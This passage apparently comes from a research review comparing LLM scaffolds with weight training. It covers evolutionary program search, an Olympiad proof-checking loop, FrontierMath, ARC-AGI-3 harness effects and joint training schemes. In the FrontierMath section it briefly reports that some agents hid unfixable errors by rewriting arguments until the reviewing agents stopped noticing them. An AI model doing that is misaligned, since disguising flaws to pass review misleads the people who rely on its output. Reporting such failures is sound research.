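Saving time can also raise the score. The scaffold that Miyai and colleagues selected for GPT-5.6 Luna continues as soon as a command finishes. The original scaffold waited a fixed time after each command, which used up a quarter to a third of the time allowed for a task, and about a fifth of the attempts ran out of time. A faster or stronger model that already finishes within the limit would gain no accuracy from this change, but it would still finish sooner.

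### A test that would decide it

A decisive test would follow one family of models through several generations and run a separate scaffold search for each, with the same proposer, number of trials and starting scaffold. Researchers would measure every gain on held-out tasks and compare each resulting scaffold with a competent finished product such as Codex, since a 2-point gain over a competent scaffold can be a 20-point gain over a crude one.

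A scaffold's gain can shrink simply because a stronger model already scores near the maximum. To rule this out, researchers would need tasks of widely varying difficulty. They would compare the models on one common set of tasks, and also on tasks that are equally hard for each model, such as those it solves 20% to 80% of the time under the starting scaffold. They would then have to remeasure the starting scores on the chosen tasks, because some would have landed in that range by luck.

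Researchers could also run each generation's scaffold on the next model. If the old scaffold stopped helping but a search for a new one still found a large gain, only the old scaffold's fixes would be out of date. If the search also found almost no gain, scaffolding would have less left to improve.

The test would have to be large. Liu and Han found that swapping scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, with one run per task, researchers would need about 800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that one model gains 5 points more than another. The largest benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used have 500. Running each task several times would reduce the number of tasks needed, and cheaper scaffold searches would help pay for the extra runs. Miyai and colleagues cut the cost of a search with GPT-5.6 Luna from $117 to $30 by testing each new scaffold on only a fifth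 of the tasks, chosen mostly from those on which earlier scaffolds had given different results. The resulting scaffold solved one task fewer than the one from the full search.

If gains fell with each model generation by every measure, even on tasks matched in difficulty to each model and with a new scaffold search for each one, scaffolding would be losing its value. If gains fell on tasks shared by all models but held steady on the matched ones, scaffolds would still be useful at the limit of what each model can do, and that limit would keep moving. If gains in accuracy disappeared but the cost per solved task kept falling, a better scaffold would mainly save money.

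## Cases where scaffolding reached results the model alone did not

Several research groups have published results that a frozen model apparently could reach only with a scaffold. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the model scored with a simple scaffold or none, and what it would have scored with as many attempts or as much computation as the better scaffold used. It also requires knowing what the scaffold added from outside the model, such as a checker, a person's plan or a retrieved text. Most of the claims come from mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

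### FunSearch

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position. Sums wrap around at 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Of the nine vectors with two entries, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size four. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to zero. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for vectors with up to six entries.

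Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found a cap set of 512 vectors with eight entries each, larger than any known before. Their system, FunSearch, combined a frozen model with an evolutionary loop, which keeps the better candidates and makes new ones from them:

1. People wrote an evaluator that scores candidates, and a skeleton program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that does not break the rule. The skeleton lacked only the function that assigns the priorities.
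2. The system showed the model two earlier versions of that function, the lower-scoring one first, and the model wrote a new version.
3. The system ran the new program, discarded it if it failed or took too long, and otherwise stored it with its score.
4. The system built the next prompt mostly from high-scoring versions. It kept several separate populations of programs, so that one early idea could not crowd out the rest.

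The largest cap set of vectors with n entries has roughly C<sup>n</sup> members, and FunSearch raised the known lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated groups of entries symmetrically, and used that to raise the bound further.

Nobody had found these results before, so the bare model could not have copied them from its training data, and nobody could have put the answer into the prompt. But people did supply a method, a skeleton that guaranteed every set was valid, so the model only had to suggest a better order for adding vectors.

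FunSearch drew about a million samples from Codey, a Google model trained on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried removing parts of the system and report that each part mattered. Their results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code, which suggests that the loop and the evaluator account for much of the success. FunSearch found something its model had not learned in training, but it is less clear how much the evolutionary part of the loop added to plain sampling with a good evaluator.

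### AlphaEvolve and plain sampling

Google DeepMind introduced a successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. It also keeps a population of programs, has language models alter the better ones and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person starts the process by supplying expert instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for a range of mathematical problems, often by small amounts.

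Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether such results need evolution at all. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and gave three methods $20 of model use on each. AlphaEvolve itself is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. It competed with two much simpler methods:

- **Independent sampling** asks the model for up to 2,000 programs with the same prompt and keeps the best.
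- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, then adds three randomly chosen working programs to each prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts afresh. It never favours the better programs.

All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The table compares their results with AlphaEvolve's and with the best known before it.

| Problem | Better if | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
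|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
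| Spacing 16 points evenly | Lower | 12.890 | 12.8893 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.6359 | 2.6360 | 2.632 | 2.6359 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. On the uncertainty inequality and the 16-point problem, independent sampling also beat the best results from before AlphaEvolve. By the usual definition, those two improvements are elicitation, because the model could reach them within 2,000 attempts from one fixed prompt.

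AlphaEvolve stayed ahead of both simple methods on the other five problems, where neither method reached the older record. The four problems on which sequential sampling caught up all ask for a fixed list of between 3 and 78 numbers, while the other five set no such limit on the size of the answer. Evolution may matter more when there are more possible answers to search. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much bigger budget and more expert help, so the table does not show how much of its lead came from evolution. With the same budget as the simple methods, ShinkaEvolve beat the older record on the second autocorrelation inequality and they did not, although this was a single run.

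Two other systems give mixed evidence about larger budgets and better designs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source evolutionary system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine at equal budgets. These results show that some evolutionary systems work better than others, but not that evolution beats plain sampling. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs when experiments cost hundreds of dollars each.

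### What people put into the search

Gideoni and colleagues got their largest improvement on the uncertainty inequality by rewriting the problem. The answer is a function that is a sum of standard polynomials, and the search chooses how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve's version of the problem allowed only the first few polynomials, while Gideoni and colleagues allowed more and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then found 0.3482, an improvement of 0.0039 on the earlier 0.3521 and roughly twenty times what any search had gained with the old version.

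Hints in the prompt also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. The same hints made both simple methods perform worse, perhaps because the prompt's writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's mistakes.

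*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues point to an observation in that paper that a good formulation, or a relevant theorem in the prompt, could decide whether the search improved a result or got stuck.

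These findings weaken the case for evolution more than the case for scaffolding. Independent sampling still needs an evaluator to find the best of 2,000 programs, and the evaluator is part of the scaffold. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore good evidence that a model with a dependable checker can make discoveries. Evolution adds little or nothing at equal cost on four of the nine problems. Nobody yet knows how much of the gain on the other five came from evolution.

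Gideoni and colleagues found even less benefit when they searched for scaffolds to solve AIME competition problems with GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model. Two search systems and random sampling each designed scaffolds that could call the model up to ten times per question. All the chosen scaffolds did worse on new problems than a hand-written majority vote. The searches had scored each scaffold on only 90 answers, so they often picked one that had scored well by chance. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds on more answers before choosing, random sampling found one about as good as a vote over ten answers.

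### A proof-checking loop at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year, and each solution must be a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a loop in which one model writes a proof, looks for faults in it and repairs them:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to be rigorous and to admit if the proof is incomplete.
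2. The model reviews its solution and improves it.
3. A second prompt has the same model check each step and report critical errors and gaps in the reasoning.
4. Optionally, the model goes through the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.

The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. If serious errors keep appearing, the loop gives up and a new run starts from the beginning.

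The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models. Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7%, although five sixths is 83.3%. They compare it with an independent evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions. There, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, xAI's Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Because the models picked the solutions themselves, they may have passed over some correct proofs and solved more problems than these scores suggest.

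It is unclear whether the two methods used similar amounts of computation. With ten rounds of checking and correction, a single run of the loop would take roughly 27 to 37 calls, about as many as the 32 samples. But Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" without giving a count, so the loop may have used several times as much computation.

However, extra samples might not have closed the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in a call. Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on its first try, and that this was too little for a typical IMO problem. Each of the 32 samples has the same limit, but the loop gets past it because a later call can continue from an unfinished proof, much as another round of search helped the agents that Zhai and colleagues tested.

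The loop had little outside help. It used no web search, code or other tools, and the same model solved the problems and checked the solutions. Early versions included hints to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Huang and Yang later solved both without the hints, using more computation. They describe their loop as converting the models' latent capabilities into proofs, so they see the result as elicitation.

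All three models failed Problem 6 even with the loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie, and the checks did not lead to a correct proof. A loop built on a single model may not correct an error that the model makes both when solving and when checking.

MathArena also ran the loop on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had published their code, so the code could not have been tuned to those problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. The Olympiad result is therefore well supported on how the bare model scored and how much help came from outside the model, but it still lacks a comparison at equal computation.

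### A research system on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers designed the problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, as short research projects. In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%, or about nine problems.

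*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that its developers built as a workspace for mathematicians and adapted to run alone for the test. They did no special training. A coordinating agent splits a problem into lines of work, and other agents search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review one another's reports. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers could not adjust anything to the questions.

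Three of the 23 problems had not been solved by any system Epoch had tested before. This is stronger evidence than the average score that the scaffold reached new results, because it compares the scaffold with many other models as well as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the system missed two problems that earlier systems had solved.

The two scores come from very different amounts of computation. Epoch's usual scaffold gives a model a Python interpreter and a fixed limit on tokens. The AI co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or model calls and could work for up to 48 hours on each problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier systems. Their results therefore do not show how many of the 23 problems Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved in repeated attempts at the same total cost.

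Some of the scaffold's agents could also use Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that uses much more computation, so part of the gain may come from a stronger solver than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate set of 100 research-level problems, the full system beat a single call to Deep Think, which suggests that Deep Think does not explain the whole gain.

Zheng and colleagues describe three problems from that set. In one, about tilings, the system turned the question into a logic puzzle and solved it with a standard program, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried to solve it by theory alone. In another, the system looked up the exact conditions of a theorem that those two models applied too loosely. The third solution needed several rounds of review to remove logical errors. The first two gains came largely from code and published mathematics, and only the third resembles the Olympiad loop.

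Reviewing agents can also fail. Zheng and colleagues found that some agents that could not repair an argument rewrote it until the reviewers no longer noticed the error. Other reviews never reached agreement, and the reasoning got worse with each round.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) lists a correction that Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Both the 48% and the 19% predate the correction, and the faulty problems could have affected the two systems differently.

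Newer models have also outscored the scaffolded system. A mathematician who helped write Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% on it by the summer of 2026. That score may come from the corrected problems, so it is not directly comparable with the AI co-mathematician's. Still, a later model seems to have matched, within months, much of what the AI co-mathematician could do that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not. The case is still evidence of what one frozen model could do with outside help, but the unequal computation makes the size of the gain uncertain.

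### Hand-built scaffolds for unfamiliar games

The designers of ARC-AGI-3, the set of visual games without instructions, tried to keep human ingenuity out of the scores by giving every model in the official ranking the same short prompt and no tools. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that a score achieved with a scaffold built for the games reflects the intelligence of the scaffold's builders as well as the model's.

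The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives the extreme example of a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, with no contribution from a model. Similarly, the ALFWorld scaffold that Ding and colleagues examined never called its model.

The foundation also hired researchers to build more general scaffolds. The researchers could see only three public games while building them, and the foundation then tested the scaffolds on all 25. The effect differed greatly between games. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

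The foundation's example does not clearly support its conclusion that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to new ones, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the builders had. The results are better explained by a strategy in the scaffold that suited some unseen games very well and others not at all. The 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send the right moves, so the format did not cause its earlier zero on TR87. But we cannot tell how much of the solution the strategy supplied without knowing what it contained.

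### Two scaffolds for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's scores under two scaffolds on the same 55 non-public games. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort under each scaffold. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
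|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The scaffolds differ in what they keep from one request to the next. Astra reasons at length before each move in text that users do not see. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that Astra writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning, and it uses OpenAI's compaction feature to condense the record when it grows too long.

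OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold did not keep the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

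Some of the pattern in Astra's scores fits this explanation. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because, without hidden reasoning, more of its thinking went into the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. Under the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons between companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the games. Under this harness, the model must decide what to write down as part of the test. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

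TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That gain of about 55 points comes from the model, and the further 37 points come from the scaffold.

More computation cannot explain those 37 points. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. It supplied no knowledge of the games, since everything it kept came from Astra's own play and reasoning. Of all the cases here, this one therefore most clearly rules out extra computation and outside help as explanations. However, the published scores do not show how many levels Astra would complete under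 the Standard harness with several fresh attempts at each game.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets a model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Wang and colleagues saw large gains on the public games when their agents could write such tools. ARC Prize describes results like these as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no tools, not even a notepad.

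Supporters of the elicitation argument can say that Astra could already play the games and that the Standard harness discarded its work. Those who credit the whole system can answer that Astra needs something outside its weights to hold that work, and that it scores 62.7% when it has only its own short notes. OpenAI adds that its models learn during training to reason with their earlier thoughts still in view. Astra's training therefore partly explains why the Provider Adapter works so well.

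## What training the weights adds that a scaffold does not

One way to find the limit of scaffolding is to train the model instead and compare the gains on the same tasks. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with small Qwen3.5 models, then combined scaffolding with training. A model with 2 billion weights answered questions that need a Wikipedia search and solved competition mathematics with a Python tool, and a model with 4 billion weights solved chess puzzles.

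WHALE alternates between training and scaffold search:

1. With the scaffold fixed, the model makes eight attempts at each training question. A verifier marks them right or wrong, and the model trains only on the right ones. The updated model then attempts the next batch.
2. With the weights fixed, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the records of earlier scaffolds and writes three new ones per round, using the method of Lee and colleagues. The search tries each scaffold once on 256 questions and keeps the best.
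3. Training resumes under the new scaffold.

In the main experiment, each training phase covered 60% of the training questions and each search phase ran for six rounds. The researchers compared WHALE with training alone and search alone, each given about as much training or search as WHALE received in total, and with a version of WHALE that could change only the prompts. The table shows the percentage of test attempts that were correct.

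| Method | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold search alone | 38.29 | 0.42 | 19.82 |
| Training alone | 38.27 | 15.42 | 22.17 |
| Training and prompt search | 35.34 | 17.92 | 25.68 |
| Training and full scaffold search (WHALE) | 48.34 | 24.79 | 29.83 |

The mathematics figures are scores on 60 AIME problems with eight attempts each. Scaffold search alone produced 2 correct answers in 480 attempts, and training alone produced 74. These scores are also roughly the gains over the untrained model, because the grader found no final answer in any of that model's responses.

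These scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best point of each run by its score on the test questions. WHALE also received both the training budget and the search budget, while the two simpler methods received one each. Its lead of 10 points on 700 search questions is probably too large for these advantages to explain, but its lead in mathematics was measured on far fewer problems.

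### What limited the model on each task

On mathematics, about 96% of the untrained model's responses hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing. The search included shorter responses, different numbers of turns and a final step to recover an answer, but the best of its 180 scaffolds produced a readable answer in only 3 of 480 responses. Training cut the share of unfinished responses to 31%, because the correct attempts the model learned from had all finished within the limit.

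One AIME problem asks how many of the 40,320 numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22, and how far that count is from 2025. The untrained model reasoned in prose for 20,035 characters, never used the Python tool and ran out of tokens mid-sentence. After WHALE, the model received the same opening prompt, wrote a short program that checked every number, and gave the correct answer, 279. Because the model trained on its own attempts, it could probably write such a program before training. If so, training brought out an ability that the scaffold search had not.

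Scaffolds can sometimes fix unfinished answers, despite the failure on mathematics. On the chess puzzles, the untrained model reached its token limit in 2,025 of 2,048 attempts, yet scaffold search alone brought its score to 19.82%. The search could not raise the token limit, and the mathematics score might have been higher with a larger one.

On the search questions, scaffold search raised the share of correctly formatted responses to 99.98%, slightly higher than training did. It also raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, by rewriting the model's queries and changing how many documents were returned. Training improved retrieval only modestly, but it made the model better at using the documents it retrieved. When those documents contained the answer, the trained model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57%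 for the untrained model under searched scaffolds.

In the formula p = r × a, scaffold search mostly raised r, the chance of finding the page, and training mostly raised a, the chance of answering correctly from it. Each method alone reached about 38%, scaffold search after 30,720 attempts and training after 530,432. However, these counts leave out the computation that Opus 4.7 used.

### A short search as a diagnosis

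Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest running a short scaffold search before doing a lot of training. Six rounds of search take 4,608 attempts, less than 1% of the number that training alone used on mathematics. A large gain from the search means that the scaffold was limiting the model's performance, while almost no gain suggests that the weights were.

A scaffold search that fails on an untrained model can become useful after a little training. After WHALE's first training phase, six rounds of search raised the number of mathematics responses with a readable answer from 4 to 21 out of 480. Sixty rounds on the untrained model had raised it from 0 to 3. The untrained model may have succeeded too rarely to guide the search. If a model solves one problem in 250, a trial on 256 problems produces about one success, which is too few to tell a better scaffold from a lucky one.

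Training the model longer before the search did not produce a larger gain. When the researchers used the full training budget and then the full search budget, the mathematics score rose only from 15.42% to 15.63%, or one more correct answer in 480. The score kept improving on the 256 problems used in the search, so the search was probably overfitting to them. Kim, Lee and colleagues also think long training fits the model too closely to the scaffold it trains under.

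The best of five fixed schedules used shorter training phases, each covering a fifth of the questions, and reached 28.33% on mathematics. With two rounds of search per phase instead of six, the score peaked at 16.67% before the run became unstable and the researchers stopped it. They compared the schedules on the test set, so the best score may be partly due to luck. A version that ended each phase when its training score stopped improving did not require choosing among schedules, and reached 26.46% on mathematics and 52.82% on the search questions.

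### When a scaffold makes training possible

A better scaffold can also produce correct attempts to train the model on. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, alternated between choosing worked examples for the prompt and fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on HotpotQA, school arithmetic and classifying iris flowers from measurements. Llama-2 got every flower wrong with the plain prompt, so there were no correct attempts to train on. Choosing worked examples raised its accuracy to 56.7%, and adding fine-tuning and a second round of choosing examples raised it to 65.3%.

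Combining fine-tuning with prompt optimization gave the best score in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but it was often only slightly better than prompt optimization alone. On HotpotQA, Mistral scored 17.2% at the start, 22.9% after fine-tuning, 33.8% after prompt optimization and 37.6% after both. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) followed up this work with reinforcement learning, adapted to programs that call a model in several roles.

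Reinforcement learning has the same need for some early successes. GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail, which leaves nothing to learn, is

p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>.

The chance that a model fails all of eight independent attempts is about 92% for a task it solves 1% of the time and 6% for one it solves 30% of the time.

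*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in customer-service agents built on Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. The agents had to follow a company's written policy, which the scaffold stored in separate documents that the model opened as needed. After failed conversations, the same model added rules to those documents and was then trained with GRPO under the new rules. In the first airline round, the added rules cut the number of training tasks the agent failed in all four attempts from 71 to 42 out of 300.

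### Facts and habits

Zhang and colleagues then tested the rules and the trained weights separately on 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks that had not been used to write the rules or train the weights. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Version | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents and weights | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| New rules only | 77.4 | 68.5 |
| Trained weights only | 78.3 | 62.5 |
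| Both | 85.1 | 75.5 |

The rules and the trained weights helped with different tasks. On the 15 airline tasks that the original agent failed in all four attempts, the agent succeeded 27% of the time with the rules alone and 5% with the trained weights alone. On the airline tasks that the original agent had always solved, it succeeded 99% of the time with the trained weights and 93% with the rules. By the usual definitions, the scaffold did more here to expand what the agent could do, and training did more to make its success reliable.

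The new rules helped partly because they repaired a flaw in the starting scaffold, which split the policy across separate documents. For example, the baggage allowance appeared only in the document on new bookings, which the agent often did not open when a customer wanted to change an existing booking. The split affected 14 of the 15 tasks. An agent with the whole policy in its prompt scored 67.5% on the airline tasks, almost as much as the agent with the new rules.

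Training did not store the missing facts in the weights. Without the rules, the trained model failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it skipped the booking document. The allowance formula had been in its prompt during training, so the model never had to memorize the formula.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another comparison, found that training could replace the scaffold's help in some cases. The researchers used DeepPlanning, a test of planning multi-day trips. They searched for a better scaffold and then trained the models on the models' own best attempts under it. Scores on the 72 held-out tasks run from 0 to 1, and differences below about 0.035 are within noise.

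| Version | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, original weights | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved scaffold, original weights | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Starting scaffold, trained weights | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Improved scaffold, trained weights | 0.379 | 0.449 |

The larger model did as well with training as with the better scaffold, and combining the two added nothing, though the smaller model did gain from the combination. Gai and colleagues found that a student of the same size could not match a teacher that used 85 calls, but the scaffolds here mostly changed how a single agent worked, which may be easier to learn.

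Scaffold search mainly stopped the models from repeating the same tool call or running out of steps. About a quarter of the 9B model's attempts still ended in a poor plan without either problem, and training the weights cut that share from 28% to 5% on the held-out tasks. Tian and colleagues attribute this limit to their search, because the reports given to the proposer never broke down why plans scored badly. A first attempt to supply that information, with a different model, brought no clear gain.

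On WebArena-Lite, a test of website use, the improved scaffold raised the 9B model's score from 25.6% to 34.4% on 117 unseen tasks. The most useful edit kept the last two web pages in the prompt instead of one. Training on attempts made with this scaffold added nothing. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can absorb a gain that comes from what the model writes, but not one that comes from what it is shown. The baggage results support this, although neither study trained a model with more than 12 billion weights.

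### Models trained inside their own scaffold

Companies now train models to work inside particular scaffolds, as OpenAI did with Astra. This makes it harder to tell what the models can do alone, because they were trained for use with the scaffold.

*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) is a developer's account of this approach for TaoLive's digital-avatar agent. Before training the weights, the developers revised the scaffold around a fixed model, and accuracy rose from 82.40 to 92.55 after two revisions. The third and fourth revisions added rules for rare cases but made accuracy or effectiveness worse, so the developers went back to the second.

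Training can also make a working scaffold less effective. *VACE* (2026) warns that instructions written for an early version of a model may become too restrictive after training. According to *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), teaching a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's complete attempts can make the weaker model work less well with a scaffold designed for it. Correcting the weaker model only at particular points in its own attempts avoided this problem.

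Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, measured this damage on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They trained one model to write scaffolds and another to do the tasks, in long alternating phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find out why, they ran one saved scaffold with two successive versions of the task model:

| Version of the task model | No added scaffold | With the saved scaffold |
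|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

Most of the fall came from the task model itself, which lost 34.5 points even without the scaffold. The scaffold also became more harmful, lowering the earlier version's score by 4 points and the later version's by 17. In one task, a bug in the scaffold's code kept it from registering that a sponge was already clean. The earlier version still finished the task in 14 turns. The later version could also finish in 14 turns without the scaffold, but with the scaffold it went back to cleaning and used up all 50 turns.

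Training both the task model and the scaffold writer on the outcome of the same attempts, with several measures to keep them coordinated, reached 97.0%. Training only the task model reached 89.5%, and training only the scaffold writer reached 80.5%. In the same study, WHALE, which trains in short alternating phases, also reached 80.5%, so such phases do not always beat plain training.

### Whether the plateau moves

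Let J(θ, h) be the score of a model with weights θ under scaffold h, with a fixed budget of attempts and tokens. The best score that any scaffold can give those weights is

C(θ) = max<sub>h</sub> J(θ, h).

This limit cannot change while the weights stay fixed, so a customer who can use a model only through a company's interface has the same limit until the company releases new weights. Training changes the weights, so it can raise the limit. It can also lower it, as probably happened in the failed ALFWorld run.

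A search that levels off shows only that the limit C(θ) is at least as high as the score it reached. When a search starts improving scores again after training, as WHALE's did, training may have raised the limit, or the search may have found scaffolds that would have helped the old weights too. Running the new scaffold with the old weights would help separate these explanations.

Wu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in their successful experiment, using scaffolds and task models saved at rounds 48 and 144. Replacing the first scaffold with the one from round 144 raised the later model from 92.5% to 96.5% and the earlier model from 91.5% to 95.0%. The scaffold from round 48 also raised the earlier model to 95.0%. Most of the gain was therefore already available to the earlier weights. But the two models differed by only 1.5 points without a scaffold, so we can infer little from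 this about a case like WHALE's, where the untrained model could hardly finish an answer.

Once a scaffold gives a small frozen model the right tools and information, further gains depend on whether the model can use them. *HarnessX* calls this limit a "scaffolding ceiling" and proposes training the model in the same loop as the scaffold to get past it. *Co-Harness* (2026) reports that the gains from combining the two also shrink, from an average of 15.0 points in the first round to 5.4 in the second. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B gained 0.7 points in the second round and Qwen3-32B gained 2.0, which *Co-Harness* interprets as a sign that the smaller model was near its reasoning limit. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 1.3-point difference can't show where either model's limit lies.
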